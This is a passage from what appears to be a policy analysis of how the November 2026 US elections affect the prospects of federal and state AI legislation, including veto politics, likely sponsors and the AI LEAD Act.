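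The elections of November 2026 made federal legislation more likely, but not necessarily these bills. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would need President Trump's signature. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026) also expects the threat of a veto to matter, and hopes it will lead to a light-touch law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

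Hawley is an obvious sponsor for a federal bill, but he will lose his subcommittee chairmanship when his party loses the Senate. Durbin is retiring, so another Democrat will have to lead the party's side if the AI LEAD Act is reintroduced. State legislatures can pass the model bill without the president's approval, unless Congress preempts state law first.
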